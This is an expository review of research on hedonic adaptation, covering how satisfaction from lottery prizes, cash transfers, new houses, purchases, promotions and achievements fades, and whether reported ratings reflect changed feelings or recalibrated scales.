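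Moving to Opportunity, a randomised American housing programme that helped poor families move to less poor neighbourhoods, suggests a lasting benefit. Galiani and colleagues report that Ludwig and colleagues (2012) studied the families 10 to 15 years later and found that a fall of 13 percentage points in neighbourhood poverty raised well-being by about as much as a 60% higher income would. But moving to a new neighbourhood changes much more than housing, including schools and exposure to crime, and some of these benefits may have grown over time.

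### A thousand dollars a month

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial that measured the same people's feelings year by year. The trial gave 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month, about 40% of their households' previous income, for three years from November 2020 to October 2023. A control group of 2,000 people received $50 a month.

In the first year, recipients reported less stress than the control group, by almost a tenth of a standard deviation, and less mental distress. By the second year, neither difference was significant. In the third year, the estimate for stress was slightly higher for recipients than for the control group. Life satisfaction followed a very similar pattern. The paper's January 2026 revision still reports these results. Averaging over all three years, with more weight on the later ones, Miller and colleagues can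 rule out an improvement in mental health of more than 0.028 standard deviations.

The results on food suggest that this wasn't fast and complete adaptation, even though it looks like it. Recipients had less trouble affording food in the first year, but that advantage disappeared too. Being able to afford food depends mostly on a person's circumstances, so the recipients' financial lead over the control group had probably shrunk. Miller and colleagues note that recipients were paying more rent and had larger monthly debt payments, which they may have struggled to keep up, while their net worth hadn't grown substantially. Relatives may also have asked for a share of the money. As the payments neared their end, recipients also had to prepare for living on less.

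OpenResearch's *How Does Unconditional Cash Affect Health?*, an account by the organisation that ran the research, adds inflation and the end of pandemic aid as possible causes. Both also affected the control group, so they could explain the result only if they changed how much difference an extra $1,000 made. Inflation did reduce what the money could buy, but not nearly enough to wipe out the whole effect. OpenResearch also suggests that a year of relief may have made people more aware of stress afterwards. This is close to adaptation, because people would be judging their stress by a new standard.

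The recipients' gain was also smaller than the payments suggest. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year relative to the control group. This reduced the income difference between the groups from $11,400 a year to roughly $9,600.

### Cash transfers in poorer countries

There is much more research on cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of cash transfers*, combined the available studies and found that recipients' subjective well-being was 0.13 standard deviations higher after an average of two years, and their mental health was 0.07 standard deviations better. Larger transfers had larger effects, whether size was measured in absolute terms or relative to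 recipients' previous income.

A positive effect after two years doesn't show whether the effect is shrinking. *Effects of unconditional cash transfers on family processes and wellbeing among mothers* reports that, in the McGuire meta-analysis, the impacts declined over time after the payments ended. This decline isn't clear evidence of adaptation, because recipients who haven't saved or invested the money are poorer again once the payments stop, which is a good reason to become less satisfied.

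### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people were happier than poorer people at any one time, but that average happiness in the United States had not risen as the country grew richer. Dignum and colleagues discuss two explanations for this, which is now called the Easterlin paradox. One is that people adapt to higher incomes. The other is that people judge their income against other people's, so they gain little when everybody's income rises together. Adaptation can help explain why average happiness stays flat, but if it were complete, people who had been rich for years would be no happier than anyone else. Social comparison can explain both why average happiness stays flat and why richer people are happier.

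*The Price of Happiness* (Killingsworth, 2024) found evidence against another common explanation, that extra income stops mattering once people have enough. In a large American sample, average happiness rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of income, from $10,000 a year to over $500,000. A 10% higher income therefore went with about the same difference in happiness for rich and poor. Some economists also doubt the paradox itself, because in some studies income and well-being rise together over time.

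The Swedish results count against complete adaptation as an explanation, since the winners' extra life satisfaction lasted. They can't show whether people care about absolute or relative income, because a prize raises both. In a computer simulation by Dignum and colleagues, when simulated people compared themselves with others, a change in income had more lasting effects if it reached only a few of them. That would fit both the Swedish winners and the flat national averages. It fits the new houses less well, because fewer than a tenth of households got one in about 40% of the settlements, and the gain still faded. Galiani and colleagues also found no difference in fading between the better-off and worse-off families within a settlement.

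### Can the findings be reconciled?

Money may improve people's judgement of their lives without doing much for their moods. That would explain the gap between life satisfaction and mental health in Sweden, but not why the Swedish gain lasted while the slum dwellers' gain faded, because both gains were in how people judged their lives. In the American trial, the improvements in stress and life satisfaction faded together. Killingsworth's data don't show a difference between mood and judgement either, since happiness in the moment and life satisfaction both rose steadily with income.

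The questions also differed in how much of life they covered. Galiani and colleagues treat "quality of life" as an overall measure, but their appendix describes it as the family's quality of life "in that house". A person answering that question is likely to think about the building, whereas the Swedes were asked about their lives as a whole, so the two results are less directly comparable. Satisfaction with one part of life does not always fade faster than satisfaction with life overall. In Sweden, the effect on satisfaction with finances was the largest of the four and the only one that shrank with time. But the Germans who moved to better homes stayed more satisfied with their housing for five years, while their life satisfaction never changed.

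Satisfaction with the new houses faded even though the families were extremely poor. Frederick and Loewenstein had suggested that people do not adapt to improvements in basic needs, which would have made the houses the more lasting gain. The families did get far more satisfaction per dollar than prize winners in Sweden. Two years on, a $1,000 house still raised satisfaction by 0.25 standard deviations, nearly seven times the lasting effect of a $100,000 prize. Romero et al. (2021) also found larger average effects on psychological well-being in poorer countries than in rich ones (0.115 standard deviations against 0.067), though partly because the programmes differed. So poor people seem to gain more, but there's little sign that they adapt less.

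Wealth may work differently from income or a house. A family with savings can worry less about the future and keep spending on new things, whereas an 18-square-metre house stays as it is. The Swedish data give some support to the first idea, because the effect of the prize on life satisfaction was 73% smaller once the economists accounted for satisfaction with finances. How long the money lasts also matters. The Americans knew their payments would stop after three years, while a Swede with $100,000 could spread it over twenty.

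Lindqvist and colleagues could test part of this directly, because some scratch-card winners received a lump sum and others monthly instalments for 10 to 50 years. The effect on life satisfaction was clearly positive only for the lump sums. This is weak evidence that wealth matters more than income. The monthly prizes were worth more on average, so each dollar may have mattered less. The difference was also one of two significant results among the study's 20 tests for differences between groups, and one would be expected by chance.

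The two lottery results are simplest to reconcile if the Swedish gain had already faded before anyone measured it. If part of a gain fades at a rate of a = 0.5 a year, 97% of that part is gone after five years. If the Swedish winners, like the families with new houses, kept 40% of their initial gain, the effect of $100,000 would have started at about 0.09 standard deviations and settled at 0.037. A survey that began in year five would then have shown a stable effect.

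Earlier lottery studies measured people sooner after winning, but they are too imprecise to test this. Kuhn and colleagues (2011) surveyed Dutch winners after six months, and their results are compatible with $100,000 changing happiness by anywhere from −0.53 to +0.31 standard deviations. Apouey and Clark, using British data, found a larger effect on life satisfaction after two years than after one, the opposite of fading. But their average prize was under $6,000, so the margins of error are very wide once the results are scaled up. Small studies like these also tend to overestimate effects. Lindqvist and colleagues calculated that an earlier Swedish study of mental health had at most about a 6.5% chance of detecting a realistic effect, and that a significant result from such a study would overstate the effect almost sevenfold on average.

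Early fading would make both results consistent with the pay-rise model, with some of the gain temporary and some permanent. It would also mean that the forecast of complete disappearance after 28 months is wrong, or that houses differ from money. A further survey of the same settlements after five years could help settle which. For the houses, the share that lasts is probably no more than 0.4, because the gain at month 16 may already have been smaller than it was when the families moved in. No such share can be calculated for the Swedish prizes, because the survey measured only the satisfaction that lasted and nobody knows how large the initial gain was.

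## How long does the pleasure of a purchase or an achievement last?

Most purchases are small enough that researchers can hand out the objects in a laboratory and repeatedly ask people about them. In these experiments, happiness with a cheap object falls noticeably within days. Achievements are harder to study, because nobody can assign promotions or medals at random. The letdown after an achievement may also come from no longer having anything to work towards, which is rarely a factor with purchases.

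### Stickers, songs and paintings

Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, collected four experiments in which people rated the same thing more than once. Chugani and Irwin (2020), in *All eyes on you*, had students choose a sticker and put it on an everyday object. Nelson and Meyvis (2008) played people songs. Chugani, Irwin and Redden (2015), in *Happily Ever After*, showed people paintings, and Yang and Galak (2015) showed people pictures from an image search. The drops in rating below come from Curmei and colleagues and are on a 100-point scale.

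| Item | When people rated it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker | Over 3 days | 4.5 |
| Song | 10 seconds in, then 1 minute in | 15 |
| Painting | Over three 15-second viewings | about 12 |
| Picture | Over six 10-second viewings | 1.75 or 7.75 |

The two figures for pictures are for low and high sentimental value. Curmei and colleagues list the bigger drop under high sentimental value, but they probably swapped the labels, because Yang and Galak's main result was that people adapt less to things with sentimental value, according to *Sentimental Value* (Martinovich, 2016), a summary for the university where Yang worked.

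The song lost 15 points in 50 seconds. At that rate the sticker would have lost all 100 points in under six minutes, so the two experiments are probably measuring different things. The song looks like a case of satiation, which wears off during a break, and Galak, Kruger and Loewenstein (2011), in *Is variety the spice of life?*, showed how short the break can be. They asked 106 people to pick their three favourite songs from a list of 21. Some then heard their top choice nine times, while others heard a shuffled mix of all three. The songs came either back to back or with a minute between them. Afterwards everyone rated the whole session from 1 to 9:

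| | Back to back | One-minute gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite song only | 4.65 | 6.21 |
| Mix of three songs | 7.44 | 4.33 |

Enjoyment of the favourite song fell over the nine plays when they came back to back, but not significantly when there were gaps between them. (The gaps also made the mix much less enjoyable, which recovery from satiation doesn't explain.) If a minute's silence is enough to restore most of the pleasure, we can learn little from the song and painting experiments about how the pleasure of owning something changes over a year.

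Of the four, the sticker is the best model of a purchase because it stays on the laptop or water bottle between ratings. Its ratings fell slightly, but three days is too short to tell whether the decline was nearly over or had barely started.

Pleasure in the same object can also fade faster or more slowly depending on the situation. Chugani and Irwin found that people adapt more slowly to a product when they think others are admiring it. The dissertation *Social forces and hedonic adaptation* adds that they adapt faster when they think others dislike it. Chugani and colleagues found that people tire more slowly of products that fit an identity they currently have in mind, as a university mug might for someone thinking of herself as a student. According to the dissertation, people resist tiring of something that represents who they are because they feel uncomfortable when they start to. Some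 of them may therefore have tired of the product and only been reluctant to admit it on a questionnaire.

Owning a product may make the pleasure of it fade faster. In *Deriving Happiness from Consumption*, Wu found that people stayed happy with a product longer when they used it without owning it, possibly because they were more excited while using it.

*Bored?* (O'Brien, 2026) describes an experiment by O'Brien and Smith in which people who ate popcorn with chopsticks enjoyed it more than people who used their hands, but only in the first of two rounds, because by the second the chopsticks were no longer new. Who benefited from a purchase made a longer-lasting difference. O'Brien and Kassirer gave people $5 a day for five days and told them to spend it in the same way each day. Those who bought themselves a treat, such as the same coffee every morning, lost their enjoyment faster than those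 who spent the money on someone else, for example by putting it in a tip jar. Five days is still a very short time. In a follow-up where everyone played the same game, people tired of it more slowly when their winnings went to a charity they had chosen.

### Wanting and having

All of these experiments start once the person has the item. In *When Wanting Is Better than Having* (2013), Marsha Richins compared people's emotions about products before and after they bought them. Materialistic people, meaning those who think possessions are important for happiness and success, felt strongly positive before the purchase and less so after it. People who scored low on materialism didn't show this pattern as strongly. Richins traced much of the difference to materialistic people's expectation that the purchase would change their lives, for instance by improving their relationships or making them more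 confident.

At least part of this decline between the week before the purchase and the week after must come from the end of anticipation, or from disappointment, rather than from hedonic adaptation, because a person can't get used to owning a car before buying it. Researchers who measure adaptation to a purchase will therefore see more apparent fading if they take the first rating before the purchase than if they take it on the first day of ownership.

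### Possessions and experiences

People are often advised to spend money on experiences instead of things. Van Boven and Gilovich (2003) found that people reported more happiness from purchased experiences, such as concerts and holidays, than from possessions. People may adapt to experiences more slowly. *Happiness, Consumption and Hedonic Adaptation* (Nicolao, 2009) tested this over two weeks.

Nicolao gave 335 students three "lab dollars" to spend. In half the conditions, they could buy an object worth about $3, such as a keychain, a deck of cards or a can holder, to take home. In the other half, they could buy a song, a video clip or a video game to enjoy in the laboratory. They rated their happiness with their choice immediately and again after seven minutes, a day, a week and two weeks.

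Happiness with the objects changed faster. The ratings fitted a power law better than a straight line, so they changed by a constant proportion with each tenfold increase in the time since the purchase. On such a curve, half of the proportional change between the first minute and the end of the second week happens in the first two hours and twenty minutes. In the pay-rise model h soon levels off, whereas a power law drops steeply and then keeps falling slowly. The ratings cover only two weeks, and 39% of the students were missing by the end, so they are not enough to show which shape is right over several years.

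Adapting more slowly to an experience is an advantage only if the experience was good. Nicolao found that when purchases had turned out badly, experiences were no better than objects, and for some people they were worse. People seem to get over a bad keychain, but they still remember a boring film as boring.

People may seem to adapt more slowly to experiences partly because an experience ends and leaves nothing to get used to. After two weeks the keychain was still there, but the song had ended within minutes of being chosen, so a student who rated it later was judging a memory. Nicolao's next experiments offer some support for this explanation. Some students saw or heard the first 35 seconds of their experience again before each new rating. Over the first day, their ratings changed faster than those of students who got no reminder, as the ratings of objects had. The effect came mostly from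 bad experiences, and reminders made no significant difference to good ones. In a third experiment, describing the experience in a few sentences had no such effect.

Later work supports the general finding but narrows it. Weingarten and Goodman (2021) combined 141 studies in *Re-examining the Experiential Advantage in Consumption*. Experiences still had an advantage, but it shrank after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. It was also smaller for purchases that turned out badly and for experiences that people had alone. Lee, Hall and Wood (2018) found the advantage only among people of higher social class, perhaps because people with less money cared more about whether a purchase would last.

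Weidman and Dunn (2016) asked people how they felt over the two weeks after a purchase, instead of asking them to look back on it. Objects made people happy more often, but experiences gave more intense happiness. This makes sense if a person uses a speaker every day but goes to a concert once. Which kind of purchase gives longer-lasting pleasure therefore depends on whether researchers count moments of pleasure or ask for an overall judgement afterwards.

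### Does variety help?

If people get used to whatever stays the same, they might get more from their money by spending it on many different pleasures. Gladstone, Ruberton and colleagues (2024), in *Does variety in hedonic spending improve happiness?*, tested this with a measure that ecologists use for the diversity of species:

variety = −Σ pᵢ·ln(pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of a person's spending on pleasures that goes to category i. Someone who spends everything on cable television scores 0, and someone who splits the money evenly between two categories scores ln 2, or 0.69. Two people in the study each spent £1,229 on pleasures in a year. One scored 2.19, equivalent to an even split among about nine categories, and the other scored 1.33, equivalent to an even split among about four.

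The researchers first studied 527 customers of a British bank, using records of over 200,000 transactions. Customers with more varied spending on pleasures were slightly more satisfied with their lives (a correlation of 0.12), and the link remained after the researchers adjusted for income, wealth and total spending. Across three samples, with the same adjustments, the combined correlation was only 0.04 for life satisfaction and 0.09 for positive moods, so variety accounted for less than 1% of the differences in either.

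Gladstone and colleagues surveyed two of the samples again after five months to find out whether variety causes happiness. In the British sample, people whose spending had been more varied over those months were a little happier than their earlier answers predicted. The researchers found no such effect in the American sample, which was larger and for which they had registered their plan in advance. Total spending on pleasures did predict well-being in that sample, which they had not expected from the theory.

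Participants also recalled purchases from either seven categories of pleasure or one. Those who recalled seven thought the purchases had contributed more to their happiness, by about a quarter of a standard deviation when two experiments were combined. But the difference might reflect people's beliefs about variety rather than its actual effect on happiness. It was also unclear whether variety mattered more for pleasures than for practical purchases.

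These findings don't show that variety slows adaptation, because the researchers measured how happy people were, not how fast their pleasure in each purchase faded. People who vary their spending might be happier for other reasons, even if they tire of each purchase at the usual speed.

### Promotions, new jobs and medals

Sheldon and Lyubomirsky (2012) give "the delight over a promotion" as an example of a feeling that fades. In *Extra Status and Extra Stress*, Johnston and Lee (2013) compared Australian workers' answers to a panel survey before and after a promotion. Promoted workers were more satisfied with their jobs in the short term and felt better paid and more secure. The promotions had almost no effect on life satisfaction, and two years later the workers' mental health was significantly worse.

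Adaptation alone can't explain that last result. In the pay-rise model, a person who keeps her gain can fall back to her starting point but never below it. The promoted workers also had longer hours and more stress, and those effects lasted. If people get used to the title and the money faster than to the stress, they can end up less satisfied than before the promotion, even if the title and the money do them no harm.

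Satisfaction rises and falls in a similar way after a voluntary job change. Boswell, Boudreau and Tichy (2005) followed senior managers for five years. Those who changed employers grew less satisfied before they left. Their satisfaction jumped when they started the new job and then declined, a pattern the researchers called the "honeymoon" and the "hangover".

As with divorce, a baseline taken from the unhappy final months in the old job exaggerates the gain. The hangover may also come partly from new information. A new employee doesn't yet know which colleagues are difficult, and the employer has an incentive to show the job at its best during recruitment. If she is less satisfied after a year because she has found out what the job is like, the decline reflects learning rather than adaptation.

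Diener and colleagues cite a study of life events in general by Suh and others, which found that events affected people's happiness only if they had happened within the past two months. The finding covers both good and bad events, most of them presumably smaller than a new career, so it is a poor guide to any particular achievement.

Much of the evidence about the letdown after sporting success comes from interviews. In *'Post-Olympic blues'*, Howells and Lucassen (2018) interviewed four Olympic athletes about the period after the Games, when public attention disappeared and ordinary life resumed. Such interviews can show that some athletes feel empty after the event they trained for, and why they think they do, but not how common the feeling is or how long it usually lasts. They also can't show whether winning makes a difference, which would require measuring both medallists and athletes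 who narrowly missed a medal, starting well before the Games.

### Goals that fit the person

Psychologists have better data on smaller personal goals. In their 1999 paper on goal striving, Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot asked students to list their goals for a semester and say why they were pursuing each one. A goal was "self-concordant" if the student pursued it out of interest or because it expressed her own values, rather than out of guilt or pressure from others. Students put more sustained effort into self-concordant goals, were more likely to attain them, and gained more well-being when they did. For example, a student who likes chemistry would gain more from an A in the course than one whose parents chose it for her.

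Their explanation is that such goals lead to experiences people need, especially feeling competent, in control of their own lives and close to others. However, the students weren't randomly assigned to their goals, and those who acted out of interest may differ in many other ways from those who acted out of guilt.

A semester is also too short to show that the gain lasts. Sheldon and Houser-Marko (2001) followed first-year students through two semesters. Those who attained their first-semester goals were better adjusted at the end of that semester and chose more self-concordant goals for the next. Attaining those goals brought further improvement. But because the students had new goals in the second semester, their continued improvement doesn't show that the first success was still making them happy.

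Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009) followed college graduates for a year. Those who made progress towards goals such as close relationships and personal growth had better psychological health. Those who made progress towards wealth, fame or an attractive image did not, and they showed more signs of ill-being. Both results suggest that how much an achievement adds to well-being depends on what it is and why the person pursued it. Neither result shows how quickly people adapt, because researchers would have to keep asking people about the same achievement after they had stopped working towards it.

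### Getting used to success, or missing the chase

A runner trains for three years to finish a marathon in under three hours, does it, and feels flat a month later. She may have adapted, so that being a sub-three-hour runner now feels normal. Or she may still value the result as much as ever but miss the training, which gave her something to do every morning and a reason to do it.

Förster, Liberman and Higgins (2005) showed that a goal loses its grip on attention once people reach it. They asked people to look through a series of pictures for a particular combination, a pair of glasses followed by a pair of scissors. While people were still searching, they recognised words related to glasses unusually quickly. After they found the combination, this advantage disappeared, and the related words became harder to bring to mind than they were for people without the goal. Both effects were stronger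 when people had more reason to want to succeed. (Some formal models of motivation include the same idea, with a goal that stops attracting once it is reached.)

The experiment measured reaction times over a few minutes, not happiness, and a picture of scissors has little emotional weight. But it does show that the mind can drop a goal at once, without slowly getting used to having attained it. A similar effect on a larger scale could leave the runner with nothing in particular to think about on her way to work.

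The philosopher Kieran Setiya makes a related argument about meaning in *Midlife* (2017). He distinguishes "telic" activities, which aim at an end point, from "atelic" ones, which don't. Writing a book and getting promoted are telic, while going for a walk with no destination and spending time with friends are atelic. Succeeding at a telic activity means finishing it, so the better a person does at the projects that give her life meaning, the sooner she removes them from her life. The satisfaction is in the future until she finishes, and then it is in the past.

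Setiya came to the problem when his own successful career as a philosopher began to seem hollow to him. He suggests valuing the process as well as the result. For example, someone writing a philosophy paper is also doing philosophy, which can continue after the paper is finished.

Setiya argues that starting another project only repeats the problem, since the new project is also something to be got rid of by completing it. That seems too strong for projects whose results people go on using. Someone who builds a house loses the building work but gains years of living there, which is atelic. The argument applies better to achievements such as a record or a title, which leave little behind except the fact of having achieved them. Evidence about adaptation can't refute the argument, because it is about where meaning comes from and would still apply to someone whose pleasure in her success never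 faded.

The small model helps to show where the two explanations of the runner's flatness make different predictions. Suppose working towards a promotion is worth 3 units of satisfaction per period, and this ends on the day the promotion arrives. If the promotion has the same effect as the pay rise with w = 0.2, the employee's satisfaction rises from 3 during the pursuit to 10, then eventually settles at 2. She ends up less satisfied than she was while working towards the promotion, although the promotion itself still makes her better off.

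Researchers could separate the causes in several ways:

- They could study people who get something without having pursued it. The families in Latin America who won a house in a draw had no long project to lose, so the loss of pursuit can't explain much of their fading satisfaction.
- They could study people whose pursuit ended without success, such as athletes whose event was cancelled for good. If they feel as flat as the winners do, getting used to winning isn't the cause, although disappointment would have to be ruled out.
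- They could see what happens when someone takes up a new project. This should relieve the flatness if it came from the loss of the old one, but should not make the old achievement feel any fresher.
- They could ask about the achievement and about life in general separately. Adaptation predicts that pleasure in the achievement itself will fade. If only the loss of pursuit is at work, the runner will be as pleased with her time as ever but less satisfied with her weeks.

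Timing would also help distinguish adaptation from the loss of the pursuit itself. Adaptation is gradual, but the pursuit ends on a particular day, so a letdown that begins the morning after a race is more likely to come from the end of training. The studies of promotions and job changes mostly took measurements a year apart, too far apart to show this difference. The interviews with Olympic athletes come closer to the moment the pursuit ended, but the athletes lost their training routine, their teammates and the public's attention at about the same time, which makes the effects of each loss hard to separate.

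## Does the feeling fade, or only the rating?

Almost all the evidence on fading consists of numbers that people gave when a researcher asked how satisfied they were. Someone who answers 7 before a gain and 7 again two years later may have got used to it. But she may also still feel better than before and have become a stricter judge. This second possibility is scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by a given number. (Some economists say "rescaling" or "scale norming".)

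Suppose Ana and Ben each move from a cramped flat to a house with a garden. Two years later, Ben has stopped noticing his garden. Ana enjoys hers as much as on the first day, but now that she knows her new neighbours, the best life she can imagine includes long holidays and early retirement like theirs. The table shows how satisfied each feels, and the best life each can imagine, on the 0 to 10 scale they had in mind before the move.

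| | Before | Just after | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's satisfaction | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Best life Ana can imagine | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Ana's answer | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Ben's satisfaction | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Best life Ben can imagine | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben's answer | 7 | 9 | 7 |

Ana's 9 out of 13 is the same as 6.9 out of 10, so she answers 7. A researcher who saw only the answers would conclude that both had adapted completely. But in the pay-rise model, Ben has w = 0 (none of the gain lasts) and Ana has w = 1 (all of it lasts).

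Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, call adaptation and rescaling "observationally equivalent". In both, a person's standard rises after a gain, but under rescaling this lowers the rating she reports without lowering her satisfaction.

People's standards can change their answers without changing what they perceive. *Are They Really That Happy?*, by Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people guessed that women earned fewer dollars than men but still described the women as more financially successful, presumably because they expected less of them. In another study, older adults rated their health higher when the top of the scale was perfect health for someone their age than when it was perfect health for a 20-year-old. When the question said only "perfect health", they seemed to assume it meant for their own age group, so their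 answers would understate how much their health had declined.

### Three tests with patients

Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, accept that recalibration happens but argue that it doesn't explain away adaptation. They base this on three studies of people with chronic illnesses, who report being much happier than healthy people expect.

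The first study tested whether patients were exaggerating their satisfaction. Researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked about their life satisfaction. They told a random half that the call came from the clinic that treated them, and the other half that a local university was surveying people in the area. The two groups reported equal satisfaction. The introduction did affect what people were thinking about, because satisfaction with health and with life were more closely correlated in the clinic group. So patients weren't exaggerating for the benefit of their clinic. But the study didn't test recalibration, since a patient who had lowered her standards would give the same high answer to either caller.

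In the second study, dialysis patients and healthy people carried handheld computers that beeped at random times for a week, and recorded their mood at each beep. The patients' moods were only slightly worse. This is much harder to explain by recalibration, because people don't need to compare their lives with the best possible life to report their mood at three in the afternoon. Asking about current mood also avoids another weakness of general questions, since people report more satisfaction with their whole lives on sunny days. Some recalibration is still possible, because after months of feeling terrible, a patient might rate an ordinary afternoon higher than she once would have.

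The third study, by Lacey and colleagues, tested recalibration directly. They recruited 265 people with lung disease, 366 with diabetes and 456 with neither. Everyone rated the quality of life that goes with 23 circumstances, from dandruff to paralysis from the neck down, on a scale from 0 (no better than death) to 100 (ideal). They then did the same for short descriptions of lung disease and diabetes. (Loewenstein and Ubel give the number of other circumstances as 26.)

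Patients did not simply give higher numbers for everything. All three groups gave the same average rating across the full list and used about the same range of numbers. Patients rated their own disease higher than healthy people did, by roughly 10 points for diabetes and 3 for lung disease, judging by the test statistics. They also ranked it higher among the circumstances, which a general rise in their ratings would not explain. Lung patients did not rate diabetes higher, nor did diabetes patients rate lung disease higher.

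This is good evidence that patients and healthy people disagree about what the diseases are like, not about what the numbers mean. It is weaker evidence about how patients rate their own lives. Lung patients rated the description of lung disease in the high 50s but their own quality of life at 73 on average. Even those who said their condition was about the same as the description rated their own lives at 72. Most of them presumably have good things in their lives that the description leaves out. But they could also use the scale as healthy people do when rating a list of misfortunes, and still judge their own lives by what is possible for someone who is ill.

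The study also found that adaptation was incomplete. Healthy people rated their own quality of life at 83, compared with 73 for lung patients and 78.5 for diabetes patients.

All three studies concern misfortunes. Recalibration after a loss makes people look happier than they are, while recalibration after a gain hides part of the improvement. Recalibration may also be more common after gains, because a promotion or a move to a richer neighbourhood introduces people to lives they hadn't considered, whereas someone with diabetes already knows what good health is like.

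Prati and Senik describe a study by Stillman and colleagues of people who applied to move to New Zealand through a migration lottery. The successful applicants had much higher real incomes and placed themselves higher than they had been before they moved, yet they reported no more well-being than the unsuccessful applicants. Stillman and colleagues attributed this to rescaling, a change in how people use the rating scale. But the migrants may also have felt less satisfied with their higher incomes because they now lived among richer people, which would be a real change in feeling.

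### Asking people to rate the past

One way to distinguish Ana from Ben is to ask them, two years after the move, how satisfied they were in the old flat. If both remember correctly, Ben will say 7, but Ana will place the same feeling on her new scale, where 7 out of 13 comes to about 5. The gap between her two answers about the old flat shows how far her scale has moved.

Prati and Senik use this idea to correct survey data. They assume that

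answer = (h − k)/d

where h is satisfaction measured on the original scale, k is how far the whole scale has shifted upwards, and d is how much it has stretched. Someone who feels an 8 will answer 7.3 if the scale has stretched by a tenth (d = 1.1), or 6 if it has shifted up by two points (k = 2). Ana has d = 1.3 and k = 0. One remembered rating isn't enough to estimate both k and d, so Prati and Senik do the calculation twice, once with only shifting and once with only stretching.

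In 1959, Americans rated their lives at 6.58 on average. In 1964, a new sample rated their current lives at 6.81 on average and their lives five years earlier at 5.92, which is 0.66 points below the 1959 average. Prati and Senik attribute 0.12 points of such gaps to faulty memory and the rest to changes in the scale. If the scale only shifted, satisfaction rose by 0.77 points over the five years, rather than the 0.23 points by which the reported averages differ. When they extend the calculation to 2008, satisfaction at least roughly doubles. In the version where the scale stretches, it reaches 17.2 on the 1959 scale, which ends at 10.

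Prati and Senik don't believe that Americans became more than twice as happy. Their correction assumes that nobody adapts at all, while taking the uncorrected ratings at face value assumes that nobody recalibrates. They think the truth is probably in between.

Ukraine is their most persuasive case. Ukrainians rated their lives about the same in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. It is hard to believe they felt equally good in both years. When Gallup asked them in 2023 to rate their lives five years earlier, their answers implied that satisfaction had fallen by almost two points on the 2018 scale. Some of this drop could be nostalgia for peacetime, and many of the people the war affected most had left the country.

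People also say their standards change. In an American sample of 1,627, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen over the past five years, 38% said it had stayed the same, and 20% said it had fallen.

### Can people remember how satisfied they were?

The method depends on memory, and some of the best evidence that memory is biased comes from Prati and Senik themselves. Their paper *Feeling Good Is Feeling Better* compared current and remembered satisfaction for more than 60,000 adults in four countries. Happy people overstated how much their lives had improved, and unhappy people overstated how much theirs had got worse. In an interview with the Association for Psychological Science, Prati and Senik described this as "a certain confusion between feeling happy and feeling better". They treated this kind of gap as a memory error, but their later paper treats it mostly as rescaling.

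In their later paper, they answer this by assuming that the average memory error is the same however far back people look. They estimated it by asking Americans to rate their lives twice, two weeks apart, and to recall the first rating at the second interview. Two weeks is presumably too short for standards to change much, so they attributed the average gap of 0.12 points between the original and recalled ratings entirely to memory error. They also asked 557 people in Britain to recall their incomes, and found that the average error was about the same for two years ago as for one.

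Incomes are a poor stand-in for feelings, though, because a person can work out her old income from her old job. To recall her old satisfaction, she may judge her old circumstances by her present standards. Richard Easterlin used this to explain why people remember the past as worse than they rated it at the time. The error would be tiny over two weeks, when circumstances have hardly changed, and large over five years. Prati and Senik's method would then count most of the error as rescaling.

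The corrected figures also fit people's lives better. In a British panel of 990 people, major events such as a new job or a new debt explained about 3% of the change in ordinary ratings over a year, but 10% to 11% of the change in corrected ones. The corrected figures also agreed more closely with people's statements about whether they were more satisfied than a year ago (a correlation of 0.53 or 0.60, compared with 0.34). But people made those statements in the same survey as their remembered ratings, so the same false memory could affect both. This problem is less likely to explain a German result, in which corrected changes predicted who would marry or have a child in the following year better than changes in ordinary ratings did.

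The results for attained goals are mixed. Among the 90 people in the British panel who had been promoted in the past year, ordinary ratings hardly changed, but corrected satisfaction rose by about 3 points out of 100. In the German data, the correction raised the estimated effect of marriage. It also turned the effect of having a child from negative to positive, though in one of the two versions the positive effect was too small to distinguish from zero. But it reduced the effect of a higher income, and Prati and Senik say they can't satisfactorily explain why. All these results cover changes over a single year, so they suggest that ratings understate some gains from the start, but they don't show whether the later decline is real.

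Odermatt and Stutzer (2019) come closer to answering that question. They used the same German questions about the previous year to check their own study of major life events. According to Prati and Senik, Odermatt and Stutzer concluded that rescaling couldn't fully explain how life satisfaction changed over time.

### Do ratings predict what people do?

If people kept changing what they meant by a 6, their ratings should predict their behaviour poorly. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this with about 700,000 observations from Britain, Germany and Australia. They looked at whether people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health predicted whether they would move, separate, change jobs or go to hospital in the following year. In 9 of 12 comparisons, a single rating predicted this better than a set of facts such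 as income, education and marital status, though often only slightly. The lower the rating, the more likely people were to leave, and the relationship was close to a straight line. It also held when Kaiser and Oswald compared people with their own average in other years.

A person's job satisfaction rating of 4 this year and her 7 last year usually reflect a real difference in how she feels. But standards could rise slowly and leave the link between low ratings and quitting mostly intact, because people with low ratings would still quit more often in any given year. A sharper test would be to follow workers whose ratings rose after a promotion and then slipped back to 6. They should quit about as often as they would have at 6 before the promotion if the feeling had faded, and less often if only the scale had moved. Kaiser and Oswald didn't run this kind of test.

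Kaiser also co-wrote a paper on the other side of the dispute, *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024). It used long interviews about how people answer the question to challenge standard assumptions, including that the steps on the scale are equal. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) tested that assumption experimentally and found that people depart from it only mildly. It then re-examined over 40,000 estimates from more than 80 economics papers. Mild departures rarely changed whether an effect was positive or negative, but they made comparisons of size unreliable. So a finding that satisfaction fell is fairly safe, but even if nobody recalibrates, a claim that 60% of a gain has gone assumes that the steps are equal.

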